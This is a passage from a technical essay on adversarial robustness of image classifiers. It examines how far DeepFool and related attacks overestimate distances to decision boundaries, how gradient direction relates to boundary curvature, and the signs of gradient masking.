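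Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues warned about this kind of mistake in 2015, with FGSM as the inaccurate measure. They trained their Network in Network for several more epochs on FGSM examples, at a tenth of the previous learning rate. They measured its robustness at successive epochs with FGSM and DeepFool, and divided each attack's score by its score for the original network. This would have cancelled any overestimate by a constant factor, but the two curves still differed. FGSM exaggerated the effect of the training and missed the loss of robustness that DeepFool measured after the first epoch.

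At least one attack's overestimate factor must therefore have changed during training. FGSM's is more likely to have changed, because the network was learning to resist FGSM examples in particular. But the experiment covered only one network and treated DeepFool's distances as correct, with no third attack to check them.

### When a biased estimate is good enough

Overestimates do no harm if they are similar in everything one compares. Carlini and colleagues' exact distances include such a case. Reluplex solved 35 of the l-infinity problems for both the normally trained network and its adversarially trained version. The true average distance rose from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. C&W's average rose from 0.042 to 0.18, a factor of 4.3. C&W overestimated the distances for both networks by about the same amount, so it measured the improvement almost correctly. (For seven of the 35 problems,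 adversarial training had brought the nearest adversarial example closer, which neither average reveals.)

DeepFool's error might vary less between images in a single network than between networks, since the architecture and training are the same. That would support comparisons such as Mickisch and colleagues' between misclassified and correctly classified images. Their comparison requires only that the average overestimate be similar in the two groups, and errors on individual images can partly cancel.

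Ranking individual images is riskier. For the parabola with $F = x_2 - x_1^2$, the true distances from the inputs (1, 3) and (0, 0.8) to the boundary are 0.702 and 0.742. After the usual stretch, DeepFool gives 0.912 and 0.816, which reverses the order. The true distances differ by only 6 per cent, and a large enough difference would have kept the order despite the error. How large it must be for a real network depends on how much the overestimate varies from image to image, which medians do not measure.

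The size of the error hardly matters for some purposes. Any sufficiently small adversarial perturbation shows that a network is vulnerable, even if a smaller one exists. Do and colleagues also did not need the nearest boundary point, because they used DeepFool only to move images across the boundary.

Speed is a weaker reason to use DeepFool than it was in 2015, when L-BFGS, the closest competitor in accuracy, was far slower. SuperDeepFool needed less than twice as many gradient computations as DeepFool on all but one of the networks in the first table. DeepFool's extra speed matters most in adversarial training, where every epoch needs new perturbations, but Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues found SuperDeepFool fast enough to train a WRN-28-10 on its adversarial examples for 60 epochs.

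## Measured angles between gradients and the shortest path

The gradient at the input can give a good estimate of the distance to the nearest boundary point even when it points well away from that point, and a bad estimate when it points almost the right way. Cosine A measures only how closely the gradient's direction matches that of the shortest displacement. Two methods get a distance from the same gradient. Extrapolation divides F by the gradient's length, which gives the length of DeepFool's first step. A search moves along the gradient, in the direction that lowers F, until the label changes.

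### One direction, two distances

The parabola shows that these quantities can differ. The current class lies below the curve for the input (2, 1) and above it for the other two inputs.

| Input | Angle between gradient and shortest path | True distance | Extrapolated | Searched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 9.2° | 0.908 | 0.728 | 0.921 |
| (1, 3) | 9.9° | 0.702 | 0.894 | 0.713 |
| (0, 1) | 54.7° | 0.866 | 1 | 1 |

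The angles in the first two rows are almost the same, but extrapolation gives a distance 20 per cent too short in one row and 27 per cent too long in the other. Extrapolation depends on how steeply F falls at the input, and F may fall faster or more slowly further on. The search is within 2 per cent of the true distance in both rows. Even the much larger angle in the last row makes the distance found by the search only 15 per cent too long.

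### Ships and planes

Yousefzadeh and O'Leary (2019), in *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks*, measured the direction and both distances on one network. They trained a fully connected network with 12 hidden layers to tell CIFAR-10 ships from planes. Its inputs were 200 of the 4,096 wavelet coefficients, numbers that describe coarse and fine patterns in the image, rather than pixels. The network classified 84 per cent of the test images correctly.

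They searched for the nearest boundary point by minimising the l2 distance from the original image, subject to the two classes having equal softmax probabilities. Unlike DeepFool, this search accounts for that distance throughout. They ran it with algorithms from three optimisation packages and one algorithm of their own, and checked that every boundary point was a valid image.

The true distance was about twice the extrapolated distance for images within 0.01 of the boundary, and sometimes 20 or more times as long for images farther away. A factor of 20 means that F falls at least 20 times as steeply at the image as on average along the gradient's path to the boundary. Softmax cannot be the cause of the underestimate, because extrapolating probabilities instead of logits makes the estimate longer.

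The factor of 20 may not carry over to ReLU networks, because the hidden units here use a different activation function. Each applies the error function, erf(y/σ), an S-shaped curve that is steep near zero and flat elsewhere. At y = 2σ its slope is less than 2 per cent of the maximum, so slopes inside the network can change greatly over a short distance. A ReLU unit has a slope of either 0 or 1.

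Yousefzadeh and O'Leary took the extrapolation formula from Elsayed and colleagues. Jiang and colleagues had already used it to study how well networks generalise. When extrapolation understates large distances by a larger factor than small ones, it shrinks the differences between images. For example, if two images are 0.008 and 1 from the boundary, and extrapolation understates these distances by factors of 2 and 20, the estimates are 0.004 and 0.05. The second image then appears to be 12.5 times as far from the boundary as the first, when it is actually 125 times as far.

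Searching along the same gradient worked far better, reaching the boundary at an average of 1.06 times the distance to the nearest boundary point that the optimisation had found. But for 7 per cent of the images, the path left the set of valid images before it reached the boundary. The paper does not make clear whether the average includes them.

The gradient's direction was less accurate. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary plotted the angle between the gradient and the shortest path for each image and described the angles as far from zero, though they gave no average. The angles tended to grow with distance to the boundary, and the smallest angle at each distance rose roughly in proportion to that distance.

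The small angles at short distances fit the proposition by Brau and colleagues that the gradient lines up with the normal close enough to the boundary. The proposition does not explain why distant images have no small angles, since the angle can be zero at any distance if the boundary is flat, for example. The increase in the smallest angles with distance is therefore a property of this network.

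One reason to doubt that the average of 1.06 holds more widely is that the network took 200 inputs instead of all 3,072 pixel values. The cosine between two random directions is typically about 0.07 in magnitude in 200 dimensions, compared with 0.018 in 3,072. A search confined to the 200 dimensions also cannot find a shorter path outside them. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary expected their observations about adversarial examples to hold for networks trained on pixels, but did not test this.

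There is also no proof that their boundary points are the nearest. The results of the optimisation algorithms almost always agreed, and the interior-point methods found a closer point than the others in fewer than 5 per cent of cases. But the searches all started from the image, so they could all settle at the same local minimum, probably one near the direction of the gradient. That would make both the angle and the factor of 1.06 look better than they are. Carlini and colleagues computed exact distances and found that gradient descent made this kind of error even on a tiny network.

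### Why a poor angle can cost little

If a flat boundary lies at distance d, a path at an angle t to its normal reaches it after travelling d/cos t. For small angles in radians, 1/cos t is about 1 + t²/2, so halving a small angle cuts the extra length to a quarter. An angle of 10 degrees adds 1.5 per cent to the shortest length, and an angle of 19 degrees makes the path 1.06 times as long as the shortest one.

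One of Yousefzadeh and O'Leary's examples shows that a moderate angle can add little to the distance. They ran an attack with a fixed l2 budget of 0.5 on an image whose nearest known boundary point was 0.178 away. The attack ended 0.494 from the image, almost three times as far, although its direction was only 12.7 degrees off. A path at that angle would cross a flat boundary after 0.182. Almost all of the excess came from continuing past the boundary, and their plot of the path confirms that it crossed much earlier than 0.494.

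On a flat boundary, an average factor of 1.06 means that the average angle is at most 19 degrees, because the factor rises ever faster as the angle grows. The average angle could be smaller. If the gradient were exactly right for half the images and 27 degrees off for the rest, the average factor would also be 1.06, but the average angle would be 13.5 degrees.

A curved boundary changes the cost. Suppose that, in the plane containing the shortest path and the gradient, the boundary is an arc of a circle with a radius of 2d. The arc can curl around the input or bulge towards it. Elementary geometry gives the extra length in each case:

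| Angle to shortest path | Boundary curls around input | Flat boundary | Boundary bulges towards input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 0.8% | 1.5% | 2% |
| 20° | 3% | 6% | 10% |
| 30° | 7% | 15% | 28% |
| 45° | 16% | 41% | misses the boundary |
| 60° | 30% | 100% | misses the boundary |

A factor of 1.06 now corresponds to 28 degrees if the boundary curves around the input and to 16 degrees if the boundary bulges towards the input. If the boundary curves around the input more tightly, with a radius of 1.1d, the same factor corresponds to 69 degrees. When the radius equals d, the input is at the centre of the circle, so the boundary is equally far away in every direction in the plane.

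Yousefzadeh and O'Leary showed that their network's boundary is far from flat over long distances. The softmax scores did not stay at 0.5 along straight lines between boundary points. About 11 per cent of the lines between correctly classified test ships left the ship class, so the ship region is not convex. But these lines are too long to show how the boundary curves around an image's nearest boundary point, so the factor of 1.06 cannot be converted into an angle.

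### The flat-boundary rule on larger networks

If the boundary were flat, DeepFool's cosine B of 0.14 on ResNet-18 would make its perturbations about seven times the minimum length. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues found that DeepFool's perturbations were about 1.5 to 3 times as long as SuperDeepFool's on most normally trained networks.

SuperDeepFool's perturbations may themselves be longer than the true distance to the boundary, but comparing two attacks on the same network avoids this problem. On a flat boundary, the length of each attack's perturbation is the true distance divided by its cosine B, so the ratio of the two lengths depends only on the two cosines.

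| Network | B, DeepFool | B, SuperDeepFool | Length ratio if flat | Measured length ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 0.89 | 0.92 | 1.03 | 1.5 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.14 | 0.72 | 5.1 | 2.5 |
| WRN-28-10 | 0.21 | 0.80 | 3.8 | 1.9 to 2.9 |

The match between cosines and lengths is imperfect. The length ratio in the LeNet row comes from a small convolutional network that may not be the same LeNet. The ResNet-18 ratio comes from a version without max-pooling, which the experimenters trained for another comparison. With max-pooling, the ratio is 4.3, much closer to the rule. The WRN-28-10 range covers two experiments in the same paper.

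On the small network, DeepFool's perturbations are longer than the cosines can explain. Overshoot is an obvious possible cause, since a path can be perpendicular to the boundary and still go too far. Another is that DeepFool reaches a more distant part of the boundary, since, as Croce and Hein point out, nothing in the algorithm keeps the search near the original image.

The deeper networks are harder to explain, because DeepFool's perturbations are shorter than the cosines suggest. Overshoot doesn't account for this, since when a line search removes it from both attacks, the ratio on WRN-28-10 is 1.8, even further from 3.8.

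One possible explanation is that the boundary bulges towards the image. A path that hits the side of a bulge can meet it at a very shallow angle without having gone much too far. If the bulge is an arc of radius R and the nearest point is at distance d, the path's length is

$$s = \sqrt{R^2B^2 + 2Rd + d^2} - RB.$$

As R grows, this approaches d/B, the length for a flat boundary. With B = 0.21 and R = 1.8d, the formula gives s = 1.8d, which matches the ratio on WRN-28-10 if SuperDeepFool's distance is the true minimum. The path would then be 39 degrees from the shortest one, even though it meets the boundary at 78 degrees from the normal. A boundary that curls around the image would make the path longer than d/B. On the parabola, the path from (0, 1) to (1, 1) has B = 0.894, so it would be 12 per cent too long if the boundary were flat, but it is 15 per cent too long.

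This calculation shows that a bulge could reconcile the two measurements, but it doesn't show that one exists. The bulge's radius is a free parameter, chosen to match a single length. The calculation also assumes that B refers to the normal at the crossing, but the cosines in the table were measured at the end of the whole perturbation, where overshoot may have lowered them.

Averaging could also hide large differences between images. Suppose B is 0.4 for 60 per cent of the images and −0.25 for the rest; a negative value is possible when the gradient is taken at a point beyond the boundary. The average is then 0.14, but on a flat boundary a cosine of 0.4 makes the path only 2.5 times too long. The reported lengths are medians, which depend mainly on typical images, while a few very poor cosines can pull down an average. Measuring B at the crossing and the excess length on the same images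 would help to separate these explanations.

DeepFool's low B is weak evidence about cosine A, because B depends on the sum of DeepFool's steps and only the first step follows the gradient at the original image. That step could head almost directly toward the nearest boundary point, and the later ones could lead away from it.

### Oblique crossings

Bell, Glickenstein and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Classification*, measured crossing angles while studying how much random noise can be added to an image before its label becomes unstable. Along a straight path from an ordinary image to an adversarial one, this amount dropped suddenly at the decision boundary. To find out why, they compared the angles at which straight paths from test images to adversarial ones cross the boundary with the angles for straight paths between two test images.

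They estimated the normal from points on the boundary instead of from the gradient of F:

1. Locate the point where the path crosses the boundary, to within machine precision.
2. Draw 5,000 random points around it, with a standard deviation of one millionth.
3. Attack each random point to get a partner on the other side of the boundary, and find where the line between the two crosses.
4. Take the direction in which these crossings vary least as the normal.

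The last step works because points on a smooth surface spread out along it but vary little perpendicular to it. Bell and colleagues report a precision of 0.003 for the normal, which they consider ample for measuring the angles. The procedure needs at least about as many points as the image has dimensions. Five thousand points are enough for a 784-pixel MNIST image but far too few for an ImageNet image, where the points would show no variation in many directions.

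Both kinds of path tended to cross the boundary obliquely, but the paths to adversarial images were closer to a right angle. One would expect this, because an attack searches for a short way across the boundary, while a line between two test images need not meet it at any particular angle. Bell and colleagues show the angles as histograms and give no averages, so one cannot compare them with DeepFool's cosines or work out the excess length.

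An oblique crossing doesn't necessarily mean that the attack performed poorly. Bell and colleagues used L-BFGS and an iterated version of FGSM on MNIST, and even an optimal l-infinity perturbation is typically about 37 degrees from the normal. Kinks in the boundary can also make the shortest path oblique. Bell (2024) conjectures that sharp corners in the boundary give rise to adversarial examples in *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning*.

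One example in that dissertation seems to conflict with the paper. Bell follows one path from a handwritten 4 to an ordinary 6 and another from the same 4 to an adversarial 6, and describes sharp curvature and shallow crossing angles on both, "especially" the adversarial one. The paper, however, found that adversarial paths cross closer to perpendicular. This pair of digits may differ from the general pattern, or "especially" may refer mainly to the curvature.

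Bell and colleagues also found that neither training gradients nor adversarial gradients, as they call the two kinds they measured, were perpendicular to the boundary. They attribute this to having more than two classes. That explanation fits loss gradients, which mix the margins of several classes, but not the gradient of F. Anyone measuring gradient alignment in a network with many classes should therefore use the margin between the original class and the one across the boundary.

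### The missing measurement on large networks

A limited literature search found no direct measurement of cosine A on a large modern network. The main obstacle is that exact methods can find the nearest boundary point only for small networks. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) avoids this problem by assuming that DeepFool returns the nearest point, and compares the gradient there with the gradient at the input. This gives cosine C, which equals cosine A only if the assumption holds. The assumption is clearly false for many images on WRN-28-10.

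A better estimate would come from running several strong attacks on each image, keeping the smallest perturbation and comparing its direction with the gradient at the input. Benchmarks such as AttackBench already record the closest adversarial example that any attack finds, so the only extra computation would be one gradient per image. The estimate could still be wrong when two boundary points are almost equally close, as they are for inputs near (0, 1) in the parabola example.

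## How curvature and training change the alignment

The gradient of F at an image points toward the nearest boundary point if its direction stays the same all the way there. How much the direction can change depends on the curvature of F, which is how fast the gradient changes from point to point. This is different from the curvature of the decision boundary, and a network with a flat boundary can still have gradients that don't point toward the nearest boundary point.

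### A bound on the angle

Let p be the nearest boundary point, at distance d from the input x. Suppose that the gradient of F changes by at most b per unit of distance between them. Then

$$\|\nabla F(x) - \nabla F(p)\|_2 \le b\,d.$$

Draw both gradients as arrows from the same starting point. The tip of ∇F(x) lies in a ball of radius bd around the tip of ∇F(p). The arrow that deviates most from ∇F(p) just touches this ball, which makes a right-angled triangle with ∇F(p) as its longest side. The angle θ between the two gradients therefore satisfies

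$$\sin\theta \le \frac{b\,d}{\|\nabla F(p)\|_2},$$

as long as the right-hand side is below 1. Since ∇F(p) is parallel to the shortest path, θ is the angle whose cosine is A. If the ratio is above 1, the ball contains the arrows' starting point, and ∇F(x) could point anywhere or be zero.

For the parabola, b is 2. The distance from (1, 3) to the boundary is 0.702, and the gradient at the nearest boundary point has length 3.49, so the ratio is 2 × 0.702 / 3.49 = 0.402. The bound then guarantees an angle of at most 23.7 degrees, or a cosine of at least 0.916. The true angle is 9.9 degrees, with a cosine of 0.985. From (0, 1), the ratio is exactly 1, so the bound gives no guarantee.

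The bound for (1, 3) is loose even though the gradient changes almost as much as it can under b. The gradient goes from (−2, 1) at the input to (−3.35, 1) at the boundary, a change of 1.35 out of a possible 1.40. Most of that change lengthens the gradient rather than turning it.

### Curvature of F and curvature of the boundary

Let u be the direction of the shortest path and v any direction along the boundary at p. Close to p, the matrix of second derivatives ∇²F has three parts with different effects:

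- $u^\top \nabla^2 F\, u$ is the change in steepness along the path. It makes DeepFool's first step too long or too short but does not affect its direction.
- $v^\top \nabla^2 F\, u$ is the turning of the gradient towards v along the path. This part lowers A.
- $v^\top \nabla^2 F\, v$, divided by the length of the gradient, is the curvature of the boundary. It decides whether p is nearer than its neighbours and how much distance a wrong direction costs.

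The bound uses a single number, b, that covers all three.

The gradient can be badly misaligned with the shortest path to the boundary even when the boundary is flat. For example, the boundary of $F = x_2 e^{x_1}$ is the horizontal axis, so the shortest path from (0, 1) is vertical and has length 1. The gradient there is (1, 1), which is 45 degrees off vertical, and moving against it reaches the boundary at (−1, 0) after a distance of 1.41. The function $G = x_2$ gives each input the same label as $F$ does, but its gradient is exactly aligned with the shortest path.

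Gradients can also point along the shortest path when the boundary is curved. For $F = 1 - x_1^2 - x_2^2$, the boundary is a circle, and from every input inside it except the centre, F falls fastest straight towards the nearest boundary point. Alignment therefore depends on how the scores vary inside a class's region, which neither the labels nor the shape of the boundary determines.

### A distance estimate with a provable error

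For their result that the gradient lines up with the normal close to the boundary, Brau and colleagues also give a distance within which the angle stays below a chosen α. If m is the smallest length of the gradient near the boundary, that distance is

$$\frac{1-\cos\alpha}{2}\cdot\frac{m}{b}.$$

The triangle argument gives the larger value m sin α / b. For an angle of 10 degrees, it is 23 times as large.

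Brau and colleagues use the result to bound the error of a search along the gradient. If the search first meets the boundary at a distance t, then t is at least the true distance d. To show that it is not much larger, they need the gradient to be at most α off and the boundary near p to stay within τd of its tangent plane. The path then has to cover d in the direction of the normal to reach that plane, and at most τd more to come out beyond the boundary, so

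$$d \le t \le \frac{1+\tau}{\cos\alpha}\, d.$$

They set τ to cos 2α, which turns the factor into 2 cos α, a number between 1.41 and 2. A larger permitted angle gives a smaller factor because it comes with a flatter boundary. Their proof also works for smaller values of τ, which can bring the factor close to 1. For example, the factor is 1.12 when α is 10 degrees and τ is 0.1.

Brau and colleagues recommend a factor of 1.461, for which α is about 43 degrees. Their theory guarantees this factor for inputs within about 0.135 m/b of the boundary, provided each input has a unique nearest boundary point and the gradient is never zero in that zone. By the triangle argument, the angle at that distance is under 8 degrees. If an input meets these conditions, no perturbation shorter than t/1.461 can change its label, so one gradient and a line search would be enough to certify robustness.

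Because m and b are unknown for a trained network, Brau and colleagues estimated the radius from data, as the smallest distance at which t exceeded 1.461 times the true distance. For a CIFAR-10 ResNet-32, the estimate was 0.13. The lower bound t/1.461 still failed for about one of the 852 images within this distance, so the estimate is not a proven radius. The theorem also requires F to be infinitely differentiable, which excludes ReLU networks, although Brau and colleagues argue that a network can be treated as a rounded version of a smooth function.

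Their experiments also provide indirect evidence on cosine A for larger networks than the ship-and-plane classifier of Yousefzadeh and O'Leary. They took the shortest perturbation found by DeepFool, DDN or a slow penalty method as the true distance and compared it with the distance found by searching along the gradient. The table gives the average l2 distances. Its last column gives the angle that would explain the extra distance along the gradient if the boundary were flat.

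| Network | Shortest found | Search along gradient | DeepFool | Search ÷ shortest | Angle if flat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet (MNIST) | 1.172 | 1.467 | 1.526 | 1.25 | 37° |
| LeNet (Fashion-MNIST) | 0.255 | 0.385 | 0.318 | 1.51 | 49° |
| ResNet-32 (CIFAR-10) | 0.283 | 0.483 | 0.346 | 1.71 | 54° |
| MicronNet (traffic signs) | 1.204 | 1.667 | 1.516 | 1.38 | 44° |

The search did much worse here than in the ship-and-plane experiment, where its average factor was 1.06. An angle of 54 degrees corresponds to a cosine of 0.59, far above the chance value of 0.018 but too low for the gradient to be a good guide to the nearest point. The boundary may not be flat, and one that curves around the image would allow even larger angles. The averages also leave out images farther than 0.5 from the boundary (2.0 for MNIST and traffic signs), and among the images included, the search was less accurate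 for the more distant ones.

On three of the four networks, DeepFool's later steps corrected part of the first gradient's error, but on MNIST, a search along the first gradient found a shorter perturbation than all of DeepFool's steps together. The reference attacks behind DeepFool's factors of 1.2 to 1.3 did not include SuperDeepFool, and the factors measured against SuperDeepFool are higher.

The search in the table tried the margin gradient for every rival class and kept the shortest result. Using only the class that scored second-highest on the image was faster but less accurate. On the traffic signs, which have 43 classes, it raised the average distance from 1.667 to 2.221.

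### Why the bound is empty for trained networks

Dividing b by the length of the gradient gives a normalised curvature, which stays the same if all scores are multiplied by a constant. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues averaged this curvature over CIFAR-10 images for a standard network and two adversarially trained ones. Multiplying the average by a typical distance gives a rough value for the right-hand side of the bound. For the standard network, the table uses the median distance on their normally trained WRN-28-10.

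| Network | Normalised curvature | Median distance | Product | Bound needs a distance below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 74 | 0.09 | 6.7 | 0.014 |
| Trained on DDN examples | 4.3 | 0.73 | 3.2 | 0.23 |
| Trained on SuperDeepFool examples | 1.7 | 1.01 | 1.7 | 0.60 |

All three products are above 1, so the bound gives no guarantee for a typical image, even on the trained networks. Training on SuperDeepFool examples cut the normalised curvature by a factor of 45, but it also moved the boundary 11 times as far away, so the product fell only by a factor of four. If gradients on these networks are well aligned on average, the worst-case bound cannot explain it.

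These products are rough because the measurements were taken at the images, whereas the bound needs the largest curvature anywhere on the path and the gradient at its end. The raw figures would also exaggerate the effect of training. Unnormalised curvature fell from 600 to 0.73, a factor of more than 800, but much of that fall came from shorter gradients, which do not improve alignment.

A gradient could turn much less than the bound allows, because the measured curvature is the largest over all 3,072 directions and only the curvature along the shortest path matters for A. If ten perpendicular directions had a curvature of 74, the others had none, and the shortest path were unrelated to the ten, the curvature along the path would typically be 74 × √(10/3,072), or about 4.2. Over a distance of 0.09, the ratio would be 0.38, which keeps the angle below about 22 degrees. But the shortest path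 may well be related to the directions of high curvature, since the network is most vulnerable along it.

### How flat the boundary is

The common view that decision boundaries are nearly flat comes from Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues cite that group's *Empirical Study of the Topology and Geometry of Deep Networks* (2018) for the finding that the mean curvature is small near the data. A small mean is weak evidence of flatness when the boundary has 3,071 directions. If the boundary had a radius of curvature of 1 along 50 of these directions and were flat along the rest, its mean curvature would be only 0.016. Positive and negative curvatures can also cancel in the mean.

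*The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* measured curvature direction by direction. For each of 100 CIFAR-10 test images, it searched for the shortest adversarial perturbation, then the shortest one perpendicular to the first, and so on for up to 50 directions. The search used a general-purpose optimiser and kept every perturbed image within the valid pixel range. The paper compared two networks with the same ResNet-50 architecture, one trained normally and one trained on adversarial examples with perturbations of l2 length up to 0.5. The table, recalculated from the paper's accuracies, shows how many of the 100 images kept their label at each perturbation length.

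| Perturbation length | Normal, 1st direction | Normal, 10th direction | Adversarially trained, 1st direction | Adversarially trained, 10th direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 54 | 88 | 95 | 100 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 11 | 88 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 72 | 96 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 81 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 19 |

On the normally trained network, a perturbation of length 0.25 in the tenth direction still changed the label of 89 images. An affine classifier with ten classes could not produce this result if pixel values had no limits. Each class has nine flat pieces of boundary around it, and at most the first nine directions are needed to span their normals. A tenth perpendicular direction would run parallel to every piece and never reach one. Pixel limits can tilt the first nine directions slightly, which could let a tenth reach the boundary, but they are unlikely to explain 50 directions for every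 image. The boundary around a typical image must therefore bend, though it could still be nearly flat close to the nearest point.

The experimenters then computed the boundary's principal curvatures, its curvatures in the perpendicular directions where it bends most and least, at boundary points for 50 of the images. Adversarial training flattened the boundary both near the images and between pairs of test images, especially near the images. Curvature was more extreme in the spaces spanned by adversarial directions than in random ones, and the difference between the two networks was also clearer there. Random sampling would therefore understate the curvature relevant to an attack. A test on a WideResNet-70 with ten images gave similar results.

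On normally trained networks, the mean curvature of the decision boundary near the images tended to be negative. The paper's sign convention is ambiguous, but negative curvature probably means that the boundary bulges towards the image. That would fit the shallow angles at which DeepFool crosses the boundary on deeper networks.

### A dispute over curvature formulas

The same paper argues that earlier studies computed boundary curvature incorrectly. Its test case is a sphere of radius r, where every principal curvature is 1/r. One of the formulas it criticises, from work by Poole and colleagues in 2016, removes the component along the gradient from ∇²F and divides by the gradient's length:

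$$\frac{P\,\nabla^2 F\,P}{\|\nabla F\|_2}, \qquad P = I - \frac{\nabla F\,\nabla F^\top}{\|\nabla F\|_2^2}.$$

In n dimensions, the average error in the paper's test is 1/(nr) in every case, for example 0.5 for a circle of radius 1. This is exactly the error that averaging n − 1 correct curvatures with one extra zero would give. The zero belongs to the gradient direction, which does not lie along the boundary, so discarding it leaves the right answer. The paper also derives ∇²F divided by the gradient's length for directions along the boundary. For CIFAR-10, the extra zero would change the mean curvature by about one part in 3,000.

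The objection to a formula in Moosavi-Dezfooli's 2019 thesis is stronger. As printed, its P lacks the division by the squared length of the gradient, so P removes the gradient's direction only if the gradient has length 1. With any other length, the parts of ∇²F that turn the gradient or change its steepness still affect the result. On a ten-dimensional sphere of radius 10, the average error was about 150,000. The thesis's measurements may still be correct, since the code may have included the division, and the paper acknowledges that earlier results may be correct in the situations studied.

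### Attacks that rely on flatness

qFool, which sees only a network's labels, relies on a normal estimated at a single boundary point. If the boundary has a radius of curvature R, a normal estimated at a distance s along it from the nearest point is off by s/R radians. An estimate from a point half a radius away is thus off by 29 degrees.

HopSkipJump (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2020), another label-only attack, re-estimates the normal at each new boundary point, so the boundary has to be nearly flat only over a single step. *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (2019) takes a similar approach but computes the normal from gradients. Its attack starts from an adversarial image that may be far from the original and follows the boundary towards the original, treating the boundary as linear within each step. The success of such attacks is poor evidence that the boundary is flat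 over longer distances, because each new estimate can correct the previous one's error.

### Training for lower curvature

CURE, short for curvature regularisation, lowers curvature directly. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues introduced it in *Robustness via Curvature Regularization, and Vice Versa* (2019). It adds a penalty to the training loss L:

$$\|\nabla L(x + hz) - \nabla L(x)\|_2^2.$$

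Here z is a unit vector in the direction of the sign of the loss gradient, and h is a small distance. The penalty measures how much the gradient changes over that distance, so training does not have to compute the matrix of second derivatives.

The bound on A involves a similar difference between two gradients. If L were F, z the direction of the shortest path and h the distance to the boundary, then the root of the penalty, divided by the length of the gradient at the boundary, would be an upper limit on the sine of the angle. But CURE uses the loss, whose gradient can change even when F's does not. In a two-class affine network with a margin of 5, the loss gradient is 75 times as long at the boundary as at the image, although both point exactly along the shortest path. Training can also lower the penalty by shortening all gradients without changing their directions.

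Adversarial training has no explicit curvature penalty, yet adversarially trained networks had lower normalised curvature of F and lower boundary curvature. The normalised curvature of F is more relevant to A, but it also includes changes in steepness that don't affect the gradient's direction. Lower curvature therefore makes better alignment plausible but doesn't establish it.

The loss of accuracy from adversarial training varies. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 classified 90.8 per cent of unperturbed CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 95.3 per cent for the normally trained one. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues report 90.8 per cent for the network trained with SuperDeepFool examples and 89.0 per cent for the one trained with DDN. However, one of the adversarially trained networks they took from RobustBench was 95.7 per cent accurate, so the loss is not inevitable.

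### Networks whose gradient is right by design

If F were the signed distance to the boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other, its gradient would have length 1 and lie along the line to the nearest boundary point, wherever that point is unique. DeepFool's first step would then land on that point. Replacing F with the signed distance to its own boundary would change no labels, so accuracy would stay the same. But a network has to learn such a function, and restrictions on its layers can make the training data harder to fit.

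One common restriction makes the network 1-Lipschitz, so that its output changes by at most 1 per unit of distance in the input. Designers can achieve this by ensuring that no layer increases the distance between two inputs. If F is 1-Lipschitz, F(x) is a guaranteed lower bound on d, because F has to fall to zero on the way to the boundary, and computing this bound doesn't require an attack. (If the whole vector of scores is 1-Lipschitz, the margin between two scores can change by up to √2 per unit of distance, so the bound is the margin divided by √2.) The restriction doesn't ensure that the gradient points toward the nearest point on the boundary, because dividing the scores of any network with bounded gradients by a large enough constant makes it 1-Lipschitz without changing the directions of the gradients.

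A gradient of length exactly 1 throughout the region between the input and the boundary is a much stronger condition. A path from x that always follows the direction in which F falls fastest reaches the boundary after a distance of F(x), so d is at most F(x). Since F is 1-Lipschitz in this region, d is also at least F(x). The path is therefore as short as possible, so it must be straight, and the gradient at x points along it. Because the gradient has constant length, ∇²F multiplied by ∇F is zero. The parts of ∇²F that turn the gradient or change its steepness along the path are therefore zero, and only the curvature of the boundary remains.

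If one class occupies a bounded region, a smooth function F cannot have a unit gradient everywhere, because it has a peak inside that region where its gradient is zero. The signed distance has kinks where two boundary points are equally near, which for the parabola happens at points directly above (0, 0.5).

Even for an imperfect 1-Lipschitz network, the average cosine between the gradient and the shortest path is at least F(x)/d, counting negative cosines as zero. This holds because F rises from zero to F(x) over the path's length d, and its rate of increase at each point is at most the cosine, or zero if the cosine is negative. The distance of any successful attack can replace d, so the nearest boundary point does not have to be found, although the bound may be lower. For example, if F(x) = 0.4 and an attack succeeds at distance 0.5, the average cosine is at least 0.8. The cosine at the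 image itself could still be below the average.

For ReLU networks, the gradient can be exactly right whatever its length, because it is constant within each linear piece. *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (2018) proves that if the decision boundary of the affine classifier in the image's own piece is no farther away than the edge of that piece, the distance to that boundary is the true minimum. One projection then gives the minimal perturbation in any lp norm, and under the l2 norm A is 1. The paper proposes enlarging the linear pieces during training so that more images meet this condition.

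## Gradient masking, and DeepFool alignment as a test for it

Curvature in F alone can make the gradient at an image point away from the nearest boundary point. A defence can also cause gradient masking, where it ruins the gradient but barely moves the boundary, so the network only looks robust. A low cosine A might reveal masking, since the gradient is misleading. *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, a preprint by Carlos Gomes, used DeepFool to test this idea.

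### Signs of a masked gradient

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from a single machine-learning conference. Seven relied on masking, and new attacks defeated six of those completely and one partly. The three researchers speak of obfuscated gradients when masking follows from a defence's design, and they describe three types:

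- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, for example because the defence contains a step with no derivative or because of rounding errors.
- Stochastic gradients change from run to run, because the defence randomises the image or the network.
- Vanishing or exploding gradients come from very long computations, such as a defence that feeds a network's output back into it many times.

To get around a step that has no derivative, the attacker runs the defence as usual but replaces that step with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. If the defence uses randomness, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws.

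Masking can also arise by accident. *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021) examines it in networks trained with a method meant to keep the training data private.

Athalye and colleagues list five signs of masking:

1. One-step attacks do better than iterative ones.
2. Attacks without access to the network's gradients do better than attacks with access.
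3. Attacks with an unlimited budget fail on some images.
4. Random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none.
5. A larger budget does not raise the success rate.

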